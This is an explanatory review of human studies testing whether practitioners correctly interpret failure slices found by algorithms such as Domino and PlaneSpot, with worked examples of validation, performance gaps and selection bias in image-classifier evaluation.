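# Human evaluation studies of whether practitioners can use discovered model failure slices

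## What a failure slice is and what people are meant to do with it

A machine-learning model can be accurate on average and still fail often on one kind of input. Researchers call a subset of the data a slice, and they are mostly interested in slices where a model makes many errors. If every record already has descriptive columns, they can find such slices by grouping the records and counting the errors in each group. Godfrey, Golab and colleagues (2025), in *Model Slicing for Responsible AI*, give a small table of sixteen loan applicants for whom a model makes thirteen correct predictions, or 81%. The model is 100% accurate for the women, 67% for the men, and only 50% for the four men aged 30 to 50.

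Photographs, recordings and free text rarely come with such columns. An engineer who wants to know how well a car detector works on vintage cars usually has no "vintage" label to group by, and reading through the errors by hand is slow. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows all 155 mistakes that ResNet18, a standard image classifier, made when picking out cars among 50,000 photographs, for the reader to scroll through and look for a trend. It is hard to see one, and several of the "mistakes" are cars that somebody had labelled wrongly.

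Slice discovery algorithms search for high-error slices without anyone naming the groups in advance. They look for slices that are coherent, meaning that the items share one feature a person could describe. A person then looks at each slice, works out what its items have in common, and acts on it. Researchers have tested how well the algorithms find slices much more often than how well people interpret and act on them.

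### From a slice to an action

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) explain why the person's role matters through the example of a company evaluating a new object detector for a self-driving car. The company runs a slice discovery algorithm on dash-cam photographs from field tests. The algorithm produces groups of photographs, which nobody can act on directly. Someone has to look at a group and put the failure into words, such as "the detector misses stop signs in snow." The company can then send test cars to snowy regions to collect more data, or delay the launch in places where it snows.

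If the sentence is wrong and the detector does just as well in snow as elsewhere, the company gets little from the winter driving it paid for. Retraining the model to fix a weakness it doesn't have can also make it worse on other groups. Missing a real failure is harmful too, because a team that has run a debugging tool and acted on its output may feel safer than it should.

In a study by Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, participants looked for failures in Google's Cloud Vision object detector and found that it missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

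The procedure has five steps: computing the slices, inspecting them, forming a hypothesis, validating it, and acting on it. A hypothesis here is a participant's description, in words, of a group on which the model underperforms. Validating it means measuring the model on examples that match the description, beyond those that suggested it.

A slice still needs validation when its description fits every image in it, although people are tempted to skip that step. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) shows that the algorithm may have left out similar images that the model classified correctly. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. An algorithm built to return errors may return only the other 10%. Someone who sees only those photographs would wrongly conclude that the model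 cannot handle such pictures at all. Snow could mislead the car company in the same way if the algorithm collected the few snowy signs that the detector missed and left out the many that it found.

Most papers that propose an algorithm test only the first of the five steps. Some report the size or error rate of the slices, which doesn't show whether a person could describe them. Others plant a failure and check whether the algorithm recovers it. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this in *Domino* with 1,235 combinations of dataset, model and known slice. In one demonstration, they trained a model to detect neckties in celebrity photographs chosen so that neckties and eyeglasses tended to appear together. The model correctly rejected 99.1% of people without neckties overall, but only 51.9% of those who wore glasses. Their algorithm, Domino, returned a slice whose ten top-ranked images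 all showed people with glasses and no necktie. Across all 1,235 combinations, it found the planted slice 36% of the time, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

That is a careful test of step one, but it doesn't show what a person would make of the slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues named controlled user studies as future work. When papers of this kind do involve people, it is often the authors who describe the top few images of each slice. Johnson and colleagues note that most such papers never check whether the model underperforms on the group described.

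### How Domino and PlaneSpot find slices

Two algorithms recur in the human studies, partly because Johnson and colleagues showed participants the output of both. Each works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent images or texts, computed so that similar items get similar lists. Clustering then groups the items whose lists are close together.

For ordinary photographs, Domino uses embeddings from CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). During training, CLIP learns to match the images in a batch with their captions. This places images and text in a shared space, where a photograph of a snowy road lies near the words "a snowy road".

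Plain clustering of these embeddings would group photographs by subject and ignore whether the model got them right. Domino therefore fits what its authors call an error-aware mixture model. The mixture treats each example as a draw from one of several clusters. Within a cluster *j*, the embedding *z* follows a bell-shaped distribution around a centre, while the true label *y* and the model's prediction *ŷ* each follow a fixed set of probabilities. The fitting procedure looks for the clusters that maximise

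$$\sum_i \log \sum_j \pi_j \; P(z_i \mid j)\; P(y_i \mid j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y}_i \mid j)^{\gamma}$$

where π*ⱼ* is the share of the data in cluster *j*. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. A high γ favours clusters full of one type of error, at some risk that the images have nothing in common; a low γ favours clusters that look alike, on which the model may be doing fine. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 and advise users to turn it down when slices seem incoherent.

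Domino fits 25 clusters to all the data, including examples the model gets right, and returns those with the largest discrepancy between predictions and labels. The discrepancy is the sum, over all classes, of the absolute difference between the predicted share and the true share. If every photograph in a cluster shows a stop sign and the detector reports one in only 30% of them, the discrepancy is |0.3 − 1| + |0.7 − 0| = 1.4, out of a possible 2. A cluster with equal numbers of misses and false alarms would score zero however many errors it contained, so the ranking depends on the mixture separating misses from false alarms.

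Domino can also caption a slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and searches a prepared list for the phrase whose CLIP embedding best matches the result. On the car detector, this procedure described one slice as photographs taken from inside a car. Other slices from the same run held racecars, police vehicles and vintage trucks, and one had no visible theme.

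PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' algorithm, takes each image's activations in the next-to-last layer of the classifier under test and compresses them to two dimensions. These activations serve as the classifier's own embedding of the image, so PlaneSpot uses no outside model. It adds a third dimension, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a small weight. It then clusters the resulting points and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

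The two rankings can disagree on the same clusters. Take a dataset in which every photograph contains a stop sign, and suppose both algorithms had found these three groups (the numbers are invented):

| Cluster | Error rate | Domino's discrepancy | PlaneSpot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 photographs, 6 missed | 100% | 2.0 | 6 |
| 40 photographs, 20 missed | 50% | 1.0 | 10 |
| 300 photographs, 30 missed | 10% | 0.2 | 3 |

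Domino would show the six photographs first, while PlaneSpot would start with the forty. Since a participant sees only the top few slices, the order affects what they can find.

It is also unclear which embedding works better. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on natural images, CLIP beat the trained classifier's activations by nearly 15 percentage points, measured by the share of a slice's top ten images that belonged to the planted slice. The gap was much smaller when the failure came from a misleading correlation, like the one between glasses and ties. Plumb and colleagues, testing on synthetic images and on photographs from the COCO dataset, found that PlaneSpot was competitive with, and often better than, Domino and two other algorithms. Both groups planted or selected the failures they scored against, and neither result shows which slices are easier for a person to read correctly.

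Work on algorithms has continued. *GH-ESD* (2025) starts from candidate hypotheses and checks them with a vision-language model and statistics, so software does part of the person's job. *CB-SLICE* (2026) explains slices through named concepts and leaves the link to model repair for later work. *CASPER* (2026) uses slices to decide which tests to rerun after a change to a system built on large language models.

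### A slice, a description or a tool

Researchers must choose what to show participants, and some options leave participants more work than others.

A fixed slice leaves the most work to the participant. They typically see a grid of images with the errors marked, perhaps with the model's accuracy on those images, and have to describe what the errors have in common. A participant who suspects that snow causes the errors cannot ask for more images of snowy signs to see whether the pattern holds.

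A failure description is a phrase or sentence that states which inputs the model fails on. Its reader need not be a developer. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) concerns people who use an AI's output in their own work, and sets out three properties such a description should have. It should be actionable, so that the reader knows when and how to overrule the AI; simple enough to remember; and significant, meaning that it covers behaviour that is common or has serious consequences. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had a language model write rules of this sort and taught them to users before the work began. A reader who gets only the description depends heavily on the person or system that wrote it. When Gao and colleagues ran two versions of Domino's captioning on strong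 ImageNet classifiers, captions that were nonsensical or did not refer to the relevant object, such as "a photo of setup by banana", made up 61.6% of one version's output and 33.3% of the other's.

An adaptive testing tool proposes test inputs and uses the person's verdicts on them to propose harder ones. In AdaVision, built by Gao and colleagues, the user types a topic such as "stop sign" and the software uses CLIP to fetch matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user marks a few of the model's answers as passed, failed or off-topic. The next search combines the typed words with the embeddings of up to three marked pictures, choosing failures first, so the results tend to move towards pictures the model gets wrong. The user can rename the topic as the pattern becomes clear, and a language model suggests further topics to try. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*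 (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, which works the same way for text, except that a language model writes the test sentences and the user keeps the valid ones.

Such a tool combines inspection, hypothesis and rough validation in one loop. The validation is rough because the tool searches for failures, so the failure rate on screen overstates how often the model fails on the topic. To estimate that rate fairly, Gao and colleagues collected images for each finished topic using only its name, and excluded those that users had already seen.

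### What a study can measure

The studies use seven main outcomes, and each supports a different claim.

| Outcome | How a study measures it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Share of a slice's items that match one description | The items have something in common that people can see |
| Ease or satisfaction | Participants' own ratings, often from 1 to 5 | How the work felt to them |
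| Correct hypotheses | Share of hypotheses that hold up on further matching examples | People ended up with true beliefs about where the model fails |
| Failures found per minute | Valid, distinct failing inputs divided by time spent | The tool makes searching faster |
| Anticipation accuracy | How often a person correctly predicts whether the model will fail on a given input | People can apply what they learned to a new case |
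| Team accuracy | How often a person working with the model's help gets the task itself right | The help leads to better answers |
| Improvement after repair | Change in the model's accuracy on fresh examples from the named group | Acting on the finding fixed something |

Some of these measures need careful use. A hypothesis counts as correct when the performance gap, the model's accuracy on a reference set minus its accuracy on the named group, exceeds a threshold the researchers choose. People can inflate a count of failures by rewording one error many times, so Ribeiro and Lundberg removed near-duplicates as well as invalid tests before counting. Even without duplicates, the failures may be scattered errors with no pattern. Fixing errors on one group can also cause errors on similar inputs. After Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a sentiment model that had been labelling neutral sentences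 about immigration as negative, it often labelled strongly worded ones as neutral too. Accuracy therefore needs to be measured on similar groups as well as the named one.

Anticipation accuracy can also improve much more than team accuracy within a single study. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, all of them long multiplications. A user who trusts every answer correctly predicts whether the assistant will succeed 80% of the time, and user and assistant together also score 80%. If the user is then told that the assistant cannot do long multiplication, they foresee all 20 failures, and anticipation accuracy rises to 100%. But the user has no calculator, works the 20 problems by hand and gets two right, so team accuracy rises only to 82%. Whether the teaching appears to work therefore depends on which outcome a researcher measures. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and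 Getting it Right* (2025) reports that teaching real users failure patterns had a positive effect on anticipation and none on team accuracy.

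## Asking people to name the failure behind a slice

In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) judged their own slices by describing what they saw in them, as developers of slice discovery algorithms often do. They did this for models that handle faces, everyday photographs, product reviews, film ratings, reading-comprehension questions and chest X-rays.

### Descriptions that nobody checked

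Their algorithm searches the model's last hidden layer for a region where the model does badly. It gives each example *i* a weight that falls with distance from a centre μ:

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

Here *xᵢ* is the example's position in that layer, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls. The algorithm then adjusts μ and τ to maximize the weighted average loss, Σ*kᵢℓᵢ* / Σ*kᵢ*, where the loss *ℓᵢ* is higher for worse answers. A minimum on the total weight keeps the region from shrinking onto a handful of the worst errors.

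The team set that minimum partly by eye. They tried regions, or "spotlights", covering from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest were too selective to show a common theme and the largest included too much, so the team settled on 2% for images. Their own sense of what looked coherent therefore shaped the slices they later judged.

The team described five spotlights for a ResNet-18 that predicted perceived gender from photographs of faces: faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. They used the dataset's age and race labels to confirm who was in each spotlight. They did not report the model's accuracy on all the young children in the dataset, although the same labels would have let them calculate it.

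Text was harder to interpret this way. The team could not see patterns in the product reviews that a sentiment model got wrong, so they listed the words that appeared unusually often in each spotlight. One list began "que, est, como", and those reviews were in Spanish, which the model had never learned. Another began "super, wearing, job, prefer, bigger", and the team named that spotlight "novels", a name few people would come up with from the list alone.

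In the chest X-rays, they noticed images with a letter R at the side and images with very high contrast, but said they lacked the radiology expertise to tell what the other images had in common. They also compared their own groups of face images with the clusters from GEORGE, an earlier method, and judged that GEORGE's images "share little in common beyond their labels". They made this judgement knowing which groups came from their own algorithm.

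For *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) recruited 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft for one-hour sessions with a tool named Barlow. Five were machine-learning engineers, four were researchers, three were data scientists and two were applied scientists, although Johnson and colleagues later called the participants industry data scientists.

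Barlow describes images using features from a second neural network, trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because people find such a network's features easier to picture. For one class at a time, it fits a small decision tree that predicts when the model under test will be wrong. One branch might contain the images for which feature 1864 is below 0.47. The participant sees the branch's error rate, its photographs, and pictures that illustrate the feature, and has to work out what the feature represents.

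The researchers asked each participant to imagine being on a team about to deploy an ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, and put three questions to them:

- Can you describe the cluster of images that this feature defines?
- Does the task need this feature, or is it a spurious correlation?
- What would you do to reduce the errors?

Each participant examined two classes. All 14 could describe the features for at least one class, and ten could do it for both. The first class always came from a set of five whose features crowd workers had already rated easy to describe, which makes the result for all 14 less impressive. The four who managed only one had either seen a feature that mixed two things, such as sky and wires, or could not tell how the picture changed as the feature got stronger. They wanted more than five example images.

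Participants suggested many next steps, most often collecting more data. One suspected that the model relied on green backgrounds to recognise tiger cats, and proposed checking whether most of the training photographs had them and, if so, adding photographs with more varied backgrounds. In the researchers' own analysis of that class, the model's error rate was 77% overall and 88% when the feature was weak. This confirms that the feature is related to the errors, but not that "green background" is the right name for it. Measuring the model on tiger cats photographed indoors would help test the name. Singla and colleagues did not test participants' explanations this way. They ended with a satisfaction survey, in which participants were enthusiastic.

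### Fifteen students and sixty slices

Johnson and colleagues had people write a hypothesis for each slice and then validated the hypotheses, a check that had been missing. The four authors had also created PlaneSpot, one of the two algorithms they tested.

They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes containing 91 types of object. They planted no failures in the model. They randomly picked five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) from those that the model detected at least half the time. For each object, they ran the algorithms only on photographs that contained it, so every error was a failure to detect it. The model detected 83% of the giraffes but only 58% of the broccoli.

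For each object, they took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they made four more "slices" by randomly sampling photographs the model got wrong, which is roughly what an engineer without a slice discovery tool would look at. That made 60 slices in all.

The 15 participants were full-time computer science students who had taken a graduate course or had practical experience in machine learning or computer vision. They each worked online for 30 to 55 minutes and received a $20 gift card. Each saw 12 slices, four for each of three objects, and each object's slices came from a different source. Three participants saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

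Participants first saw 40 random photographs of an object and the model's overall accuracy. They then saw each slice for that object as a grid of its top 20 photographs, with red borders around the misses. Nobody told them which algorithm had produced a slice, but the baseline slices looked different because they contained only errors, so every photograph had a red border. A slice from Domino or PlaneSpot could include a few correct detections, which participants could compare with the misses. Some of the algorithms' advantage over the baseline may come from that contrast.

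The questionnaire asked participants to describe the slice, click on every photograph that matched the description, and rate from 1 to 5 how difficult the slice was to describe. It also asked them to estimate the model's accuracy on images of that type and to say how confident they were in the estimate.

### One group per slice

In an early pilot, Johnson and colleagues let people describe the model's failures however they liked. Participants often named two groups, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The algorithms' developers had assumed that each slice corresponds to a single group, so the researchers changed the instructions to allow only one.

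The most important rule in the final instructions was that the description should fit as many of the photographs in a slice as possible. For example, if 15 photographs showed tennis rackets with dogs and five showed tennis rackets with people, the participant should write "tennis rackets with dogs". "Small tennis rackets" was a bad answer because it was unclear which rackets counted as small.

Asking for a single unambiguous group makes the answers easier to score, because a researcher can find examples of that group. It also hides what the pilot had shown. Someone who correctly sees two failures in a mixed slice has to leave one out, and the study has no record that they saw it.

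Asking for a description that fits as much of the slice as possible may also have pushed participants towards the wrong answers. For example, "a giraffe outdoors" would match nearly every photograph in any giraffe slice, so it follows the instructions very well. But it would also match nearly every other giraffe photograph, so the model's accuracy on the group would be close to its accuracy on giraffes in general, and the performance gap would be close to zero. A participant looking for a failure needs a description that fits the misses and leaves out most of the successes. The instructions explained that the slices were meant to reveal where the model was weak, but they still asked for a description of the slice.

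### How often the hypotheses were right

Johnson and colleagues counted a hypothesis as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on the named group than on the object generally. They found the required minimum of 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and 70 of those were correct.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Average number of photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
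|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 18 of 51 (35%) | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 20 of 41 (49%) | 12.8 |
| Domino | 32 of 44 (73%) | 12.9 |

The paper gives percentages and totals, and the table shows the counts that fit them. The paper's appendix lists group sizes of 51, 44 and 43, which add up to 138 instead of 136.

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant (p = 0.0007). PlaneSpot's lead over the random errors could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), and the difference between the two algorithms fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The researchers repeated the comparison with thresholds from 10 to 40 points. Domino beat the random errors at every threshold, but PlaneSpot did so only at 30 points. Other ways of retrieving the matching photographs changed the percentages a good deal but not their order.

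The 44 untested hypotheses described groups too rare to test, which happened more often with the algorithms' slices (about 35 of 120 hypotheses) than with the baseline of random errors (about nine of 60). One likely reason is that the algorithms led people to write more specific descriptions. Domino would still beat the baseline if all of its untested hypotheses were wrong (32 of 60 correct, or 53%) and all of the baseline's were right (27 of 60, or 45%). PlaneSpot would lose its advantage under the same assumptions.

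Participants also found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than the random errors, and by this measure Domino and PlaneSpot were about equal.

It may seem odd that people did as well as 35% with random errors. A random sample of errors does carry information, however, if the reader also knows how common a feature is among all the photographs:

$$\text{error rate in the group} = \text{overall error rate} \times \frac{\text{group's share of the errors}}{\text{group's share of all photographs}}$$

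The model missed 27% of trains. Suppose that nine of 20 randomly chosen missed photographs (45%) were taken at night, compared with eight of 40 randomly chosen train photographs (20%). The estimated error rate at night is then 0.27 × 0.45 / 0.20, or about 61%, well above the average. If 45% of all train photographs were also night scenes, the estimate would be 27% and there would be no failure to report. Participants had both sets of photographs, so a careful one could have made this comparison roughly by eye.

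### Why a tidy slice can be wrong

The same calculation doesn't work for a slice from Domino or PlaneSpot, because its photographs are not a random sample of the errors. The algorithm picked them because they were similar and the model did badly on them. It may also have left out many similar photographs that the model got right, as Plumb and colleagues warned.

Johnson and colleagues found that the number of photographs a hypothesis fitted was a poor guide to whether it was correct, although a reader would trust one that fitted 18 of the 20 more than one that fitted eight. For the two algorithms' slices, the number of matching photographs had almost no correlation with the size of the performance gap (0.08) or with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 photographs matched, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the algorithms' slices overall.

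The comparison between Domino and PlaneSpot supports the same conclusion. Participants' descriptions fitted nearly the same number of photographs for both algorithms, and participants rated the two about equally easy. Yet 73% of the hypotheses were correct for one and 49% for the other. Many studies measure only coherence and ease, and those measures would have shown little difference here.

With about 85 hypotheses, the data are still compatible with a correlation of up to roughly 0.3, so coherence may be weakly informative. Johnson and colleagues also point out that counting matches is only one way to measure coherence. The participants did the counting themselves, and a broad description would have raised the count while shrinking the gap. A measure that also considered how many photographs outside the slice fit the description might do better. Even so, the result is strong enough to rule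 out using coherence as evidence that a described failure is real, as researchers had been doing.

It also suggests that engineers shouldn't discard a slice with a moderate number of matches. For 30% of the two algorithms' hypotheses, fewer than ten of the 20 photographs matched. On these figures, an engineer who discarded those slices as noise would lose real failures about as often as false ones.

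### When three people see the same slice

Johnson and colleagues showed each slice to three people because participants in their pilot had, to the researchers' surprise, drawn different conclusions from the same photographs. People also disagreed in the main study. All three gave the same hypothesis for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. Two of the three agreed on another 45%, and all three gave different hypotheses for the remaining 30%.

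For one slice from PlaneSpot, all three participants said that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza. This is a good case for slice discovery because the group is easy to see, has an obvious name, and is narrow enough that someone could collect more examples of it.

Two annotators compared all 120 pairs of hypotheses and were told to mark a pair as synonymous only if both descriptions would pick out exactly the same photographs. "A photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" therefore counted as different, since a child can sit beside broccoli without eating it. Some of the disagreement in the results must come from people who noticed much the same thing but worded it differently.

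The scoring was also generous because it counted a pair as the same if either annotator thought so. Between them, the annotators marked 48 pairs as the same, but they agreed on only 26. If the researchers had required both annotators to agree, at most eight of the 40 slices (20%) could have had full agreement.

The rule against naming two groups probably added some disagreement too. If a slice contains ten silhouetted giraffes and ten giraffes beside zebras, one participant may name the silhouettes and another the zebras. The study counts this as disagreement, even though both participants read the slice correctly. Without the rule, both might have named the two groups and agreed.

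Singla and colleagues also found that people described the same pictures differently. In a separate study, they asked 312 crowd workers to describe the features that Barlow used, first in a few words and then at more length. Nearly every one of the 1,200 features was seen by five workers. For one that helped identify scuba divers, the short descriptions were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". Workers found this feature easy to describe, but that didn't mean they described it the same way. Longer descriptions agreed more, so some of the differences came from compressing an idea into a few words.

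A study needs more than one reader per slice, because a single participant's answer reflects the participant as much as the slice. Disagreement could help a team debugging a model, since three people who read a slice differently give the team three candidate failures to test. Johnson and colleagues suggest this, but they don't report whether the hypotheses that people agreed on were correct more often than the others. If they were, showing a slice to a few colleagues would be an easy way to decide which hypotheses to test first.

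### Better than random errors, but wrong four times in ten

On a favourable reading, the study shows that the tools help. People who looked at Domino's slices were about twice as likely to name a real failure as people who looked at random errors, and they found the task easier. PlaneSpot's creators ran the experiment and their own algorithm came second, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the result.

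Of the 85 testable hypotheses from the algorithms' slices, 33 (39%) were wrong. For PlaneSpot, about half were wrong. Participants could not have identified the wrong hypotheses from what was on their screens. If the car company in the earlier example sent out test vehicles for each description, it would waste roughly two trips in five.

Which reading matters more depends on whether a team tests its hypotheses before acting on them. A team that tests every hypothesis can tolerate many wrong ones, and the tools save it work. To end up with seven correct hypotheses, it would need to test about ten from Domino, 14 from PlaneSpot or 20 from random errors. A team that goes straight from the slice to collecting data or retraining the model has much less protection against wrong hypotheses, and the coherence result means that it can't make up for this by acting only on the clearest slices.

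Both readings depend on a strict definition of "wrong". A group on which the model is 15 points worse fails the 20-point test, though many teams would want to know about it. The percentages also don't measure how many different failures people found. If three participants all write "broccoli on pizza", they add three hypotheses to the total but identify only one failure. The study also couldn't count the failures that no slice revealed, because nobody has a complete list of what the model gets wrong.

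It is also unclear whether the participants believed their wrong hypotheses, since they had to write something for every slice, including the incoherent ones. A student might have written "giraffes near trees" because it fitted the most photographs, then estimated the model's accuracy on such pictures at 80%, close to its average for giraffes. The study would count this answer as an incorrect hypothesis, even though the student had described the slice as instructed and had not been misled about the model.

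The questionnaire collected accuracy estimates and confidence ratings that could tell these cases apart, but the paper doesn't report them. They would show how many of the wrong hypotheses were real false beliefs, and whether people were less confident when they were wrong. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the tools can mislead people. This is a reasonable inference from the descriptions alone, but the unreported answers would be more direct evidence.

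Some participants realized they had too little information to judge their own answers. Several asked to see the model's results on more than the top 20 photographs, and one wanted to retrieve other images to find out "how good my label (hypothesis) was". The researchers suggest that future tools should let people test their hypotheses this way, especially by finding examples that contradict them.

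It is unclear how far the percentages would carry over to other people and data. The participants were students looking at photographs of things anybody can recognise. A radiologist might see a pattern in X-rays that d'Eon and colleagues could not, but might also bring assumptions that lead to a confident wrong answer. The model was a small image classifier, even for 2023.

Nobody appears to have replicated the study as of December 2026. Later researchers have mostly asked participants for something else. In *VLSlice* (2023), 22 people built their own slices with an interactive tool or a comparison interface, and those with the tool collected more images in more coherent groups. *HiBug2* (2025) had four practitioners compare the system with its predecessor on coherence, coverage, usefulness and overall experience, and all four preferred the new system on every count. *Divisi* (2025) asked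 interviewees how they would use a subgroup discovery tool in their own work. These are reasonable things to study, but a tool could do well on all of them and still leave its users with false beliefs about the model.

Algorithm designers also still aim for coherent slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding a slice with unusually high error that is "as coherent as possible for convenience of interpretation". *CB-SLICE* ranks slices for human attention by how consistent the wrong predictions are and how tightly the examples cluster. Both properties may make a slice easier to describe, but whether the description is true depends on the examples that the algorithm left out, which neither property takes into account.

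In response to the warning from Johnson and colleagues, *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats a discovered slice as a source of hypotheses. Its tool, SemSlicer, works in the other direction, starting from a written description and trying to collect *all* the examples that match it, including those the model gets right.

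## Checking whether a named failure is real

Because an algorithm chooses a slice's images partly for their errors, the slice can look far worse than the group it seems to represent.

Suppose a model detects the giraffe in 70% of 1,000 giraffe photographs. In 200 of them, the giraffe stands beside a fence. The fence doesn't affect the model's accuracy, so the model detects the giraffe in 140 of those 200. A slice discovery algorithm returns 20 of the fence photographs, including 13 in which the model missed the giraffe.

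| Photographs | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All giraffes | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Giraffes beside a fence | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| The slice | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Fence photographs outside the slice | 180 | 133 | 74% |

A participant would see a fence in every photograph and accuracy at half the usual level. The description "the model fails on giraffes beside fences" would match every photograph in the slice, but it would still be false.

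A significance test on those 20 photographs would make things worse because it assumes they were drawn at random from the 200, and the algorithm didn't choose them that way. A random draw of 20 would include 13 or more errors less than once in a thousand tries, so the failure would appear very significant.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is why coherence was such a poor guide to correctness. If a model detects the giraffe in one photograph but misses it in a similar one, the difference in prediction makes Domino more likely to put the two photographs in different clusters. The researchers did not report how often a model's accuracy on a slice was misleading about its accuracy on the wider group, although they had collected most of the data needed to check.

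### Slices made only of errors

*CB-SLICE* is more selective and clusters only the images the model got wrong. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features of an image, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predict the class from those features. *CB-SLICE* describes each slice by the features that most affect which slice an image falls into.

One of its test datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Models trained on it tend to mistake land birds on water for waterbirds, but the model in these experiments classified about 80% of these images correctly. A slice from that group contains only images from the other 20%, so the model's accuracy on it is zero.

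*CB-SLICE* uses the 80% to argue that the background alone cannot explain the errors. In one slice, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size" for land birds in front of lakes. About 94% of the images labelled "medium size" show waterbirds, so this mistake pushes the model towards the wrong class. This explanation is plausible, but an engineer can't use it to decide which birds to photograph, because nobody can identify "birds that the model wrongly takes for medium-sized" by looking.

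The main measure of whether a slice captures a single failure is homogeneity, the share of its images that belong to one known problem group. On Waterbirds, *CB-SLICE* reached 0.76 with one type of training, compared with 0.24 for Domino. It calls homogeneity "a more informative and actionable evaluation criterion" than measures that reward keeping a whole group together. But the slice of fences above would score a perfect 1.0 for "giraffe beside a fence" without giving an engineer anything to act on. The paper also didn't test with people whether homogeneity is a more actionable criterion. None of its four research questions concerns a user. An engineer would most want to hear about the slices that matched no known group, and the researchers judged those by looking at examples themselves.

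### The performance gap

Johnson and colleagues define the performance gap of a model *f* on a group Φ as

$$\text{Gap}(f,\Phi)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]\;-\;\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{(x,y)\in \Phi}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

*D* is the set of all images of the object, and Φ is the set of images in *D* that fit the hypothesis. The bracketed term is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, so each half of the formula is an accuracy. A hypothesis counts as correct if the gap between the two accuracies exceeds the threshold, τ = 0.2. For the giraffes beside fences, the gap is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.

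The group is part of the set it is compared with, which shrinks the gap for large groups. If the group makes up a share *p* of the images, then

$$\text{Gap} = (1-p)\times(\text{accuracy on the rest} - \text{accuracy on the group})$$

Suppose half of all giraffe photographs show distant giraffes, and the model detects 68% of those and 98% of the others. Overall accuracy is then 83%, only 15 points higher than accuracy on distant giraffes, so the hypothesis fails. If distant giraffes made up only a tenth of the photographs, the hypothesis would pass easily with the same 30-point difference between the two groups, although fixing the failure would prevent far fewer errors.

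*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) instead compares a group with the rest of the data. It presents Slice Finder, a tool for data that already has descriptive columns, and uses the example of a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model's average loss, where higher is worse, is 0.35 overall, 0.41 for men and 0.45 for people in professional occupations. Men's loss is 0.19 higher than that of everyone else in the data, while professionals' is only about 0.12 higher. Comparing each group with the overall figure reverses the order, with professionals 0.10 above it and men 0.06 above it, because men are two-thirds of the dataset and pull the overall figure up. Readers therefore need to know which comparison a study uses before they can interpret its threshold.

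### Finding images that match the words

To calculate the gap exactly, someone would have to look at every image of the object and decide whether it fits the hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues had 180 hypotheses to check, so they estimated each gap from a sample:

1. They reworded the hypothesis as a search phrase, usually in the form "a photo of a [class] and [...]".
2. They used CLIP, the image-and-text model described earlier, to rank all the photographs of that object by similarity to the phrase.
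3. They looked through the 80 closest photographs and kept up to the first 40 that matched the hypothesis.
4. They subtracted the model's accuracy on those matches from its accuracy on a reference sample, the 100 photographs closest to the plain phrase "a photo of [class]".
5. They dropped the hypothesis if they had found fewer than 15 matches.

The third step depends on judgement, so the researchers wrote a labelling guide. For "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", the guide required at least one person in the picture and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. The researchers checked each rule against the photographs the participant had clicked as matching, to make sure it fit what the participant meant by the hypothesis.

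While labelling, they did not know which algorithm had produced the slice or how often the model was wrong on the photographs they selected. Someone who knew that the model had missed a borderline photograph might be more likely to count it as a match, and a few such choices out of 15 could decide the verdict.

The matching photographs may include the 20 that the participant had already seen. The researchers describe the matching photographs as new, but they searched the same photographs that the algorithms had searched, and their procedure has no step for removing those 20. In the fence example, a sample of 40 that included the whole slice would have an accuracy of about 54%, so the gap would appear to be 16 points when it is really zero. Removing the slice afterwards causes a smaller error in the other direction, because the slice contains more than its share of the model's errors and the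 model gets 74% of the remaining fence photographs right. Researchers can avoid both errors by splitting the photographs before running the algorithm, then finding slices in one part and testing hypotheses on the other.

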